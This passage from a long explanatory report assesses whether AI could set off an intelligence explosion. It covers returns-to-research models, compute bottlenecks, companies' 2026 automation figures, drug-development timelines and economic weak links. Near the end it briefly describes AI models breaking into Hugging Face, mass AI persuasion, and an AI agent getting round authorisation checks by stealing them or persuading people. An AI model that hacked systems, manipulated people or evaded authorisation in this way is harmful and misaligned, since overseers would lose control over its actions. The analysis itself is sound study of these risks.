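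The table shows how much this uncertainty matters. It holds β at 1.01 and starts with a doubling time of 4.5 months, about the rate at which software is making training more efficient today. Ten doublings are roughly a thousandfold improvement.

| Returns ratio r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.73 | 21% longer | 10 years |
| 1 | The same | 3 years 9 months |
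| 1.2 | 13% shorter | 2 years 2 months |
| 1.39 | 24% shorter | 18 months |
| 1.9 | 47% shorter | 10 months |

GovAI gives several reasons to distrust the existing estimates of r. Computing power grew quickly throughout the years they cover, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from bigger computers, which would make the estimates too high. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, which would make them too low. Author counts are also a crude measure of labour, because they depend on where one draws the boundary of a field.

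The meaning of A is also inconsistent. The workforce grows when AI becomes more efficient to run, but the estimates measure how much more efficient it has become to train. GovAI assumes that a gain in training efficiency increases the effective workforce by the same proportion, and calls this assumption potentially questionable.

The equation gives unbelievable results when applied to the whole increase in the workforce at once. Replacing a few thousand people with a few million AI researchers would be a thousandfold increase. With λ = 1.40, progress would be about 16,000 times as fast, or a year's worth every 33 minutes. GovAI's calculation avoids this by starting from today's pace and leaving out this sudden increase. GovAI also warns that economists have tested such equations only against growth of a few percent a year, and that the equations may not hold for extremely large workforces.

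Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, do include a jump. They imagine AI that can replace each human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. They estimate a 60% chance that the resulting explosion would produce more than three years of progress at the recent pace in one year, and a 20% chance that it would produce more than ten. They warn that these results depend heavily on guesswork and subjective judgement.

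### Adding chips and money to the loop

The discussion so far assumes a fixed amount of computing. Davidson and colleagues also model research in other sectors, such as hardware, and let higher economic output pay for more research. In their model, progress in one sector can make up for diminishing returns in another.

As a made-up example, suppose a 1% improvement in software makes software research 0.8% faster and chip research 0.4% faster, while a 1% improvement in chips makes software research 0.3% faster and chip research 0.7% faster. Neither sector can accelerate alone, because a 1% improvement in its own technology speeds up its research by less than 1%. But if both improve by 1%, software research becomes 0.8% + 0.3% = 1.1% faster and chip research 0.4% + 0.7% = 1.1% faster. Research speed rises by more than the technology does, so growth accelerates in both sectors. For any number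 of sectors, the test for acceleration is whether the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of these percentages is above 1; here it is 1.1.

The simulation that reaches a singularity within six years assumes that AI fully automates software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. Its other values come from trends in AI progress, including a doubling of the total stock of AI computing every seven months since 2022, which World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes. The 5% is modest, but full automation of software research is a very large assumption, and the six years don't include the time needed to achieve it. Davidson and colleagues find that the result holds even if AI can't do some tasks, as long as automation of the others advances fast enough. GovAI notes that there is no good data on which tasks will stay difficult.

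The loops through chips and money also depend on how fast people can build chip factories.

### Experiments need computing power

AI researchers have to test their ideas, usually by training a model. If the number of chips stays fixed, a workforce a thousand times as large has to share the same computing power for its experiments. Epoch AI estimates that experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, and the final training runs of its models used the rest.

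How much AI researchers speed up AI research depends on whether thinking can replace experiments. If every idea needs one experiment of a fixed size, a thousandfold increase in researchers adds nothing once all the chips are in use. If labour and computing each contribute half of research effort and can partly replace each other, the same increase multiplies effort by about 32, the square root of a thousand.

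Even partial replacement may not be enough for an explosion. The ratio of 1.39 is calculated as if all progress came from labour. In the simplest version of the model, if labour contributes only a share s of research effort and computing stays fixed, the ratio becomes 1.39 × s, which is above 1 only if labour's share is more than 72%. Companies' spending on each input gives a rough guide to that share. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers' salaries made up around a third of the cost of training models. That is far below 72%, although labour's share could rise if companies spend much more on running AI researchers.

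In a 2025 study, Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used variation in the relative prices of labour and computing to try to measure how easily labour replaces computing. GovAI reads the limited data as ruling out an explosion driven by software alone if experiments need proportionally more computing as the largest training runs grow. Better algorithms wouldn't help in that case. They would reduce the computing needed for a given experiment, but the best model that the same chips could train would grow by the same factor, and useful experiments would have to grow with it.

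Nobody knows whether experiments need to grow like this. Small experiments may reveal little about what works in a huge model. But researchers already predict the performance of large models from very small ones, and a bigger workforce might make these predictions more accurate. Forethought adds that algorithmic progress has in the past reduced the computing power that experiments need. Cunningham's group, which includes Whitfill and Wu, now describes the 2025 findings as inconclusive.

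A related problem is that some algorithms help only very large models. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with the equation C = min(A, T) × T, where C is capability, A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. With T fixed at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A further, even to a million, adds nothing until training compute also increases. Algorithmic progress so far has favoured large models, though this may be because companies were buying more chips every year and looked for algorithms that would use them.

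### Harder ideas and short spurts

Ideas do get harder to find, but this alone doesn't prevent acceleration. Computer chips are the usual example. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad points out that research productivity fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, as industry spent more and more to keep Moore's law going. Moore's law is roughly a doubling of hardware capacity every two years, so there were about 21 doublings in those 43 years. An eighteen-fold increase in effort is only a little over four doublings. The returns ratio for chips was therefore about 5, well above 1, even though ideas became much harder to find. (This counts spending on equipment as well as labour, which makes the ratio higher than it would be for labour alone.)

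Thorstad's example refutes an argument he attributes to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, that a constant effort doubled hardware capacity every 18 months. But the example doesn't show that r is below 1.

A more serious threat to acceleration is that AI may improve only some parts of the software. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing. If AI makes one of them a hundred times as efficient, the total computing needed falls from 100 units to 50.5, so overall efficiency less than doubles. Cunningham and colleagues call this pattern a growth spurt, in which AI progress accelerates for a while and then stalls unless AI also begins to improve the other process. Some kinds of software also have little room for improvement. For example, code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed.

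AI is likely to help most with improvements that take little time and computing power to test, such as making a model run faster. Testing whether a new model design will work at full scale takes much more of both. A company might therefore see impressive gains in the work that AI does well but little change in its overall pace of research.

AI could automate AI research without causing an intelligence explosion. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), research output rises by several powers of ten as AI takes over the work, while software quality grows very quickly but slower than exponentially. The forecast dates are later if returns diminish faster or automation proceeds more slowly.

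### Thorstad's case against the singularity

Thorstad argues that believers in a rapid intelligence explosion have assumed sustained acceleration without showing that it would occur. According to a summary by Riley Harris, Thorstad disputes the claim that AI would become many times more intelligent than any human within years or months. Thorstad considers this an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence.

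The philosopher David Chalmers proposed that any increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He observed that a small advantage in design ability let Alan Turing achieve far more than an average person could. Thorstad replies that this shows a large return at one level of ability, while an intelligence explosion needs large returns at every level it passes through. He adds that some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but didn't design the first computer.

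Estimates of r partly answer this objection because they use data from decades of research rather than a single comparison. But those data cover a limited range. GovAI accepts that r must eventually drop below 1 as AI approaches physical limits, and doesn't claim to know how much progress is possible before then. A thousandfold improvement is only about ten doublings, so it could happen even if r stayed above 1 no longer than that. Evidence from the last few years can make the first of those doublings plausible, but it is much weaker support for the tenth.

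Thorstad also doubts that increases in computing power translate efficiently into intelligence. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million-fold, from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but computers did not become 33 million times as intelligent. On problems such as chess, Go and weather forecasting, exponential improvements in hardware brought only linear gains in performance. This argument depends on how one measures performance, because gains that are linear on one scale, such as chess ratings, can be exponential on another.

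In the discussion under Harris's summary, one commenter disputes Thorstad's point that a single slow component could hold back everything else. The commenter argues that developers who run short of data can look for algorithms that need less of it, or use computing power to generate more. This weakens Thorstad's point, but only where one input can replace another, which remains uncertain for experiments. Another commenter points out that standard growth models can produce hyperbolic growth despite strong diminishing returns if AI can replace most human labour. A reply defending the paper says that Thorstad treats diminishing returns as one of several reasons to demand a strong argument for the singularity, rather than as decisive, and that he finds no such argument.

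### How long a round takes

The length of a round of improvement depends on what changes. According to GovAI, a company can put an improved AI system to work on research almost immediately, but training a new leading model can take three months or more. Hardware improvements typically require years of manufacturing and construction. A company can train an existing model further without repeating the main training run, but nobody knows how much improvement this can produce before the company needs a new model.

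GovAI's projection is hard to reconcile with the time it takes to train a model. The first doubling in the projection takes 4.5 months, but the third takes 2.6 months, which is less than a three-month training run, and the ninth takes about 16 days. Researchers can save up several months of ideas and use them all in the next model, so a long run doesn't prevent large improvements. But the AI researchers don't benefit from a new model until it finishes training.

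Better algorithms could shorten training runs. Cutting a three-month run to one week requires a 13-fold gain in training efficiency, which would take about 17 months at today's pace. The company would have to use the whole gain for speed, because using any of it to train a more capable model would lengthen the run. Forethought thinks shorter runs and cheaper experiments could allow acceleration to continue. GovAI says there is no direct evidence on how much slow processes would limit progress.

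### What companies reported in 2026

Pachocki predicted an autonomous AI research intern by late 2026 and a fully automated research system by 2028, as Lermen (2026) reports. Companies have since published figures on how much of their research is done by AI. The table includes these figures and a survey by METR.

| Measure | Result | Source of the figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approved code written by AI | From low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026 | Anthropic |
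| Research and development work that AI completes with only high-level supervision | From 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August | Anthropic |
| Lines of code merged per engineer per day | About eight times as many in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024 | Anthropic |
| Productivity gain from Claude | About fourfold | Survey of Anthropic's staff |
| Productivity gain from AI | 1.4-fold to twofold | METR's survey of technical workers |
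| Share of research computing used to run coding AI inside the company | Up 100-fold in six months, reported in July 2026 | OpenAI |
| Running time of AI agents | 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday in mid-August 2026 | OpenAI |

The companies reported all of these figures about themselves, except for METR's survey, which also relies on workers' reports of their own productivity. Most of the figures measure activity. An engineer who merges eight times as many lines of code hasn't necessarily made eight times as much progress, and an agent that runs for eight hours may achieve more or less than a person does in a day. As Li and colleagues note, OpenAI's report says that computing power grew over the same period and that people still direct the work.

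Evidence on the quality of AI's research is mixed. In April 2026, Anthropic tested its Mythos Preview model on choosing the next step in AI research, and it beat human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025. An automated system has also written a paper that passed peer review at a machine-learning workshop, although workshops can have laxer standards than main conferences. But GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study of four attempts at autonomous research that found weaknesses in both choosing ideas and carrying them out.

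The closest thing to an independent check is METR's October 2026 assessment of Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, a much smaller increase than the growth in AI-written code. This speedup doesn't imply continuing acceleration, because a company could work twice as fast for years without getting any faster.

### Whether the loop is strong enough yet

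Cunningham and colleagues try to measure directly whether AI could keep speeding up its own progress if the company added no more people or chips. They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Each additional point takes about 15% more effective compute. They estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling each year, so a 15% gain in efficiency takes about 15% more research effort. AI progress can therefore sustain itself if each point gained makes research at least 15% more productive, since that is equivalent to the extra effort needed for the next point.

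They estimate the actual gain at about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Studies of engineers' productivity at that time found no clear benefit from AI, and one influential study found that it slowed people down. If AI has since made researchers four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff reported, the average gain is 9% per point, because 1.09 multiplied by itself 16 times is about 4. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A twofold gain, the top of the range in METR's survey, would give about 4% per point.

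This comparison counts against the view that a self-sustaining acceleration has already begun, but it depends heavily on the inputs. The 15% threshold assumes a returns ratio of 1. With GovAI's ratio of 1.39, the threshold falls to about 11%. Cunningham and colleagues also mention an estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year when every stage of development is counted. With that rate, the same formula gives a threshold of about 7%, which is below the 9% estimate.

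An average over the past year and a half may also understate the latest gains. Cunningham and colleagues expect that the gain per point is rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. GovAI cites their work and concludes that the newest systems are probably approaching the threshold.

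These studies are not fully independent. Davidson and Eth, who wrote the early Forethought report, also co-wrote the GovAI paper. Whitfill worked on one of the estimates of r, the study of computing bottlenecks and the 2026 calibration. Most of the studies also use versions of the same equation, so they would share any fault in it.

Experts outside this group also disagree. In an August 2025 forecasting study, AI experts gave a median 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and superforecasters gave 8%. At a July 2025 workshop, participants with strong views mostly expected either rapid progress towards automation or an early plateau. In their report on the workshop, *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) warn that new data may not settle the matter, because the two sides start from different assumptions about how AI research works.

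Interviews with 25 leading AI researchers in August and September 2025 found a similar split. Twenty of them named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but those at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the AI systems best at research for their own use, which would leave outsiders with even less evidence.

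## What thinking alone cannot supply

AI research is unusually easy to speed up because its experiments run on computers. A biologist has to wait for cells to divide, and a physicist may have to wait for somebody to build an accelerator. Even if AI systems became far better scientists than people by 2030, their effect on medicine or energy would depend on how much of the work in those fields is thinking.

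In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, suggests considering the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning the extra results that come from extra intelligence. These returns are low when something else is scarce, just as an air force with a pilot for every plane gains nothing by hiring more pilots.

He imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed, and can do anything a person can do through a computer. He doubts both that it would transform the world within days and that it would add very little.

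### Amodei's five limits

Cells and animals take time to respond in an experiment, however fast researchers think, and scientists often need the result of one experiment before they can design the next. A project such as curing a cancer may therefore have a minimum length. In the long run, intelligence might lower that minimum by finding better methods, such as a way to learn from cells in a dish what now takes live animals.

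A field may lack data. Particle physicists, for example, have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them. Amodei isn't sure that superintelligent physicists would do much better with the same results, though they might get a bigger accelerator built sooner.

Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict far ahead, however much computing power is available. Amodei thinks good tools can get around much of the complexity in biology. With the gene-editing tool CRISPR, a researcher can change one gene and see what happens without a full model of the cell.

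People also impose constraints through laws, habits and institutions. Nuclear power and supersonic flight both worked, but regulation and what Amodei considers misplaced fear held them back. AI might help improve the clinical trial system or create places where trials involve less bureaucracy, but an AI system that respects the law would still have to wait for people to agree to the changes.

Amodei treats the last of the five limits, physical laws, as absolute. He expects the other four to hold intelligence back at first but matter less as intelligence finds ways around them, though they may never disappear.

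He guesses that powerful AI could speed up major discoveries in biology at least tenfold, which would fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten. If such AI arrived in 2030, that progress would be complete between 2035 and 2040. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) makes a similar claim about technology in general.

Amodei argues that roughly one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of progress in biology. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many could have come earlier. Biologists knew about CRISPR in bacteria in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI could pursue many at once.

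This is an informed guess by someone who has worked in biology and now sells AI. The CRISPR example is weaker than it looks, because in 1990 nobody could tell which of thousands of curious facts about bacteria would matter. In a LessWrong discussion, *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a commenter makes the opposite objection, that Amodei assumes AI will stay only slightly smarter than the best people for those five to ten years. Amodei answers that AI will probably keep improving itself, but that the other limits will reduce the effect.

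### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl described how much a program gains when only part of it runs faster. If a share f of the running time becomes s times as fast, the whole program becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

The same formula applies to research. Suppose a project takes ten years, with four spent thinking and six waiting for experiments. If thinking becomes ten times as fast, the project takes 6.4 years. If it becomes infinitely fast, the project still takes six years, so the further speedup saves less than five months.

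Better thinking can also change the experiments, whereas the formula is based on fixed ones. Suppose the six years consist of twelve six-month experiments.

| Change | Thinking | Experiments | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4 years | 6 years | 10 years |
| Thinking ten times as fast | 0.4 years | 6 years | 6.4 years |
| Instant thinking | 0 | 6 years | 6 years |
| Thinking at the old speed, half the experiments | 4 years | 3 years | 7 years |
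| Instant thinking, half the experiments | 0 | 3 years | 3 years |
| The same, with three experiments at a time | 0 | 1 year | 1 year |

Halving the number of experiments saves almost as much time as making thought infinitely fast. Running them in parallel saves more, but only if they don't depend on one another. If each of the remaining six needs the result of the one before, they will take at least three years.

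A whole field can speed up more than any single project in it. With ten times as many projects running at once, the field would eventually produce ten times as many results a year, even if each project still took six years. But the first of the extra results would still take six years to arrive. This explains how Amodei can be open to a thousand years of biological progress in five to ten years, yet very sceptical of a hundred years in one.

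The number of experiments that better thinking can save depends on how many would have been dead ends. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, models a researcher who picks the best available hypothesis with probability β and otherwise picks at random. If a fraction r of the hypotheses are productive, each test succeeds with probability β + (1 − β)r.

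Suppose one hypothesis in ten is productive. A researcher with β = 0.9 then succeeds in 91% of tests and one with β = 0.1 in 19%, so the better researcher needs about a fifth as many tests. As productive hypotheses become rarer, this advantage approaches but never exceeds ninefold (0.9 divided by 0.1). Luuk also simulated a physical field in which each test takes 100 times as long as in a digital one. Even a researcher who always chose the best hypothesis needed 902 units of time there, compared with 9.4 in the digital field.

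The ninefold ceiling depends on the two values of β. The advantage over someone who only guesses at random (β = 0) has no fixed ceiling. Nobody knows which value describes a human scientist. The model also fixes the length of each test, so it leaves out the better experimental methods that Amodei is counting on.

### Sixteen years to a new drug

Medicine has good records of how long testing takes. Paul and colleagues (2010), in *How to improve R&D productivity*, estimated that the work before human trials takes about five and a half years. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization (2021), an industry group, measured how long the later stages take in *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020*.

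| Stage | Average length | Drugs that pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finding, improving and preparing a molecule | 5.5 years | – |
| Phase 1, mainly a test of safety | 2.3 years | 52% |
| Phase 2, an early test of whether the drug works | 3.6 years | 29% |
| Phase 3, large trials | 3.3 years | 58% |
| Regulators' review | 1.3 years | 91% |

The total is 16 years. An AI system that could instantly design a perfect-looking molecule would save the first 5.5 years and leave 10.5, making the whole process about 1.5 times as fast. A molecule designed in 2030 would reach patients around 2040.

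Better predictions about which drugs work would change more than that. Only about 8% of drugs that enter phase 1 reach the market. If AI doubled the success rate in phase 2, twice as many would get through from the same number of trials, although none would arrive sooner.

Drugs that work much better would also arrive sooner. Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect any benefit. The number of patients needed is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so a drug with three times the effect needs about a ninth as many. He thinks a very effective drug could go through the whole process in about a year.

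Designing a COVID-19 vaccine took much less time than making and testing it. Moderna settled on the sequence for its vaccine in two days in January 2020, and American regulators authorised it in December, after eleven months of manufacturing and testing. Amodei thinks approval could have come after about two months of trials instead of nine. But the vaccine's effect was large and showed up within weeks. Testing a drug against ageing might take decades, unless researchers find an early sign in the body that reliably predicts the result.

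AI-designed drugs have so far followed the pattern the table would suggest. Jayatunga and colleagues (2024), in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, found that 80–90% of them passed phase 1, well above the usual rate. About 40% passed phase 2, close to the historical average, though only about ten drugs had got that far. This suggests that AI has become good at designing safe molecules, but there is less sign that it can identify which molecules will cure a disease.

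The best-known example is rentosertib, a drug for a fatal scarring of the lungs. The company Insilico used AI to choose both the target protein and the molecule to act on it, and says this took about 18 months. Human trials had begun by early 2022, and the phase 2 results came out in June 2025. Over twelve weeks, patients on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity, while those on a placebo lost 20. The trial had only 71 patients across four groups, so a larger one has to confirm the result. At the start of 2026, no drug designed by AI had won approval.

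### How much existing data can tell

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired* magazine, calls the belief that enough intelligence can solve any problem without such trials "thinkism". In *Thinkism* (2008), an essay on his blog The Technium, he imagines that the world recognises a smarter-than-human AI on 12 February 2045, Kurzweil's 97th birthday. He asks what happens the next day and answers "not much".

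Kelly argues that nobody can work out how cells age by reading every existing paper, because the papers don't contain the answer. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new without a collider. Computer simulations don't replace experiments, because researchers have to check them against real cells, which live at their own pace.

Kelly accepts that AI would accelerate science, and his argument works well against a transformation within hours or days. But it doesn't support his claim that readers needn't worry about a singularity in their lifetime. Even if experiments take months or years, enormous change is still possible over a decade or two, as Amodei's estimate shows.

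Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the opposite case in *That Alien Message*, a short story from the same year. In a world where the average IQ is 140, stars start to brighten and dim in a pattern that encodes images from another universe. Its inhabitants think far more slowly than the scientists who study the images. The scientists work out much of that universe's physics by thinking at length about a handful of images.

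Yudkowsky argues that people extract very little from the data they have, so we shouldn't judge what is possible by what a human scientist could infer. He claims that an ideal reasoner watching a falling apple through a webcam would consider general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame.

The ideal reasoner could think of both general relativity and Newton's theory as hypotheses, but it couldn't tell which was right from webcam footage. Near the Earth's surface the two theories differ by only about one part in a billion, which is too little for a webcam to measure. Better data can settle such a question, and sometimes the data already exist. In 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about since 1859.

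AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, is the best modern evidence for Yudkowsky's side. It predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence, often in minutes, while measuring the shape in a laboratory can take months or years. In 2008 Kelly ridiculed a scenario in which an AI cracks protein folding in a few hours and has a working nanotechnology device made from mail-order proteins two days later. A computer did prove able to predict protein shapes without new experiments. However, AlphaFold was trained on about 170,000 structures that laboratories had measured over some fifty years, and no comparable archive records what each of thousands of new molecules does to a sick person.

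Simulations also depend on data from physical experiments. The United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon since 1992 and relies partly on computer models to check that its weapons still work. The models can do this because scientists can compare them with data from more than a thousand earlier tests.

### Weak links in the economy

Economists apply the same reasoning to whole economies. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) treat production as a set of essential tasks, so the scarcest ones, which they call "weak links", limit total output. How strongly weak links limit output depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another.

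Suppose AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of all costs, and nothing else changes. If σ is below 1, output rises by a factor of only

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

When σ is ½, the exponent is 1 and the formula becomes 1/(1 − s), which is Amdahl's law with an infinite speedup. A smaller σ, such as the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use, makes the limit tighter than Amdahl's, and a larger σ makes it looser.

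| σ | Gain from infinitely productive software (2% of costs) | Gain from infinitely productive cognitive work (a third of costs) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |
| 1 | Infinite | Infinite |

A gain of 19% seems tiny for unlimited thinking, but the calculation probably understates the gain. It leaves out the movement of displaced office workers into the jobs that remain, and anything the unlimited thinkers might invent.

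Jones and Tonetti therefore also simulate an economy in which new ideas make machines better, and better machines take over more tasks, including research. If machines improve at the rate typical of American business since 1950, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Simulated income then becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

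A simplified version of the fast case, dA/dt = kA^p with p = 2.06, gives a singularity after about 23 years. The full simulation takes about 40, because growth can't explode until machines have taken over the last weak links. William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, illustrates the importance of the last link with an aircraft that has two pilots. Replacing one pilot with a machine doubles output per pilot, but replacing the second as well makes it infinite.

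The simulations depend on uncertain measurements. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate which tasks industries had automated in each period, a method they call "heroic". They found that machines had improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers in American business. If the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, that figure falls to 0.1 percentage points.

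The choice of σ matters even more. In a World Commerce Review column, Davidson and colleagues set σ to 1, which removes the weak links, and find that automating 13% of tasks in every sector would be enough for explosive growth. They accept that real economies have weak links but say that fast enough automation could offset them.

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces much of the disagreement between the two camps to these bottlenecks. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, partly on the view that automation will come earlier than Jones and Tonetti consider. Historical data can't settle the disagreement, because in the slower simulation the economy follows practically the same path for 75 years whether or not machines can eventually do everything.

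### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2021) asks what the economy should look like if an explosion in growth were coming. He defines a singularity as growth above 20% a year, so nothing has to become infinite. In his model, computers and software keep improving quickly. If they can easily replace other inputs (an elasticity of substitution, σ, above 1), they account for a growing share of production and growth accelerates. If they can't, their improvement eventually has little effect on growth.

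In an example with σ = 1.25 and technology that makes capital 10% more productive each year, growth takes off after about 70 years. Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* points out that the rate of innovation never changes in this example. Growth accelerates only because the fast-improving part becomes a larger share of the economy.

A 2017 version of the paper sets out six tests on American data that mostly end around 2014.

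| What an approaching singularity should look like | What Nordhaus found | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capital easily replaces labour (σ above 1) | σ is close to 1, with too little precision to say which side | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth rises | It has slowed since 1970 | Negative |
| Owners of capital receive a rising share of income | Up about half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive, but about 2100 |
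| Capital grows faster and faster relative to output | The ratio has fallen slowly since 1960 | Negative |
| Information capital becomes a larger share of all capital | It has, slowly | Positive, but more than a century away |
| Hidden gains from computers appear as faster productivity growth in other industries | No broad sign of this | Negative |

The first date comes from extending current trends until capital receives 80% of income, and the second from extending them until information capital makes up 80% of all capital. In the example, growth becomes dramatic at about 80%.

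These results show that computers had not set off an economic explosion by 2014. They are weaker evidence about 2030, because the data end before the current wave of AI and straight-line extrapolation is a poor way to date a process that is supposed to accelerate. An intelligence explosion inside a few AI companies might also barely show up in national statistics until its products spread. In a forum discussion, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, one participant accepts the tests as evidence against a singularity soon. On economic arguments alone, he would probably put the chance of one by 2100 below 50%, but would still give an early date a meaningful probability.

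### Intelligence, power and slow adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. People today have much the same brains as people in prehistory but far more power, because they have inherited knowledge, tools and institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a more intelligent AI system need not be more powerful, since people can decide what it may access and do.

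They also distinguish three things often grouped under "AI progress": better methods, useful products built with those methods, and the spread of those products through the economy. Each moves at its own pace, and the last is usually the slowest. Electric motors took about forty years to transform factories. Owners gained little by simply replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came after they redesigned their buildings to use many small motors and retrained their workers.

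Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous, and for good reason. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an AI tool for detecting sepsis that American hospitals used widely. It missed two thirds of cases when outside researchers tested it.

The comparison with electricity may exaggerate the delay. A factory owner in 1900 had to work out the new layout himself, while advanced AI could help design the changes that its own adoption requires. New companies can also build around AI from the start instead of changing old habits. And slow adoption in hospitals wouldn't hold back the company that built the AI, which can use it right away.

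### Capabilities that need no construction

In some fields, almost everything an AI system needs is already inside a computer. A programmer can run new software immediately to see whether it works. A mathematical proof needs no laboratory, and if its author writes it in a formal language, a computer can check every step. In such fields, faster thinking leads almost directly to faster results, at least until computing power runs short.

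Breaking into computers also needs little or no construction, because the targets already exist. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. An attacker can often try thousands of approaches in the time a single biology experiment takes.

Persuasion is slower because people have to read and reply, but an AI system can hold a huge number of conversations at once and learn from all of them. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested 19 AI models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Training a model specifically to persuade did more to change people's political views than using a larger model.

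Weak links can make harm easier even as they delay benefits. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that a chain fails if a single link breaks. To cure a disease, researchers need every step to work, while someone who wants to do damage may need to break only one. His examples are attacks on the financial system and on a virology laboratory.

Defenders can also use weak links to limit a more intelligent agent. Luuk simulated a digital field in which ten of the steps needed slow outside authorisation. The more intelligent agent's advantage over an ordinary one fell from 8.6-fold to 2.8-fold, because it spent most of its time waiting for authorisation. This protection fails if the agent can steal the authorisation or persuade someone to grant it.

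Using only a computer, an AI system without hands can earn money, order materials and hire people to run its experiments. It can then start many more experiments than a human scientist could, but people still work and cells still grow at their usual speed.

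## How long it takes to build things

To turn a finished design into a working factory or data centre, people have to find a site, get permits, order materials and machines, put up the building, install the machines and test them. This takes from a few months to a decade, depending on the project.

### Chip factories

AI depends on chip factories (fabs), which are among the slowest factories to build. *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021) examined about 635 fabs built on new sites between 1990 and 2020. The average fab took 682 days from the start of construction to the start of production. Japan was the fastest region, averaging 584 days. In the United States, the average rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s.

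Those figures leave out design and permits. *Challenges and opportunities in semiconductor fab planning and construction*, by the fab builder Exyte, gives an average of 19 months in Taiwan from design and permits to handover. Exyte's figures for Europe and the United States are 34 and 38 months, Semiconductor Digest reports. American fabs take longer because permits are slow and builders don't work around the clock, according to Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much*. The United States could therefore halve its building time without any new technology.

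Even a finished fab doesn't reach full output straight away. C. C. Wei, who runs the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, said in 2026 that a fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up production. SemiWiki reports that he was answering questions about Terafab, a chip complex that Elon Musk plans to build, and that he added, "No shortcuts." A new fab makes many faulty chips at first, and its engineers have to run it to find out why.

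TSMC announced its first fab in Arizona in 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase* (2026). Its second should follow in the third quarter of 2027. Hartware's *TSMCs 3-nm-Produktion in Arizona startet früher als geplant* (2026) reports that TSMC has cut the time to build a fab abroad from about six quarters to four or five as it gained experience with local suppliers and regulations.

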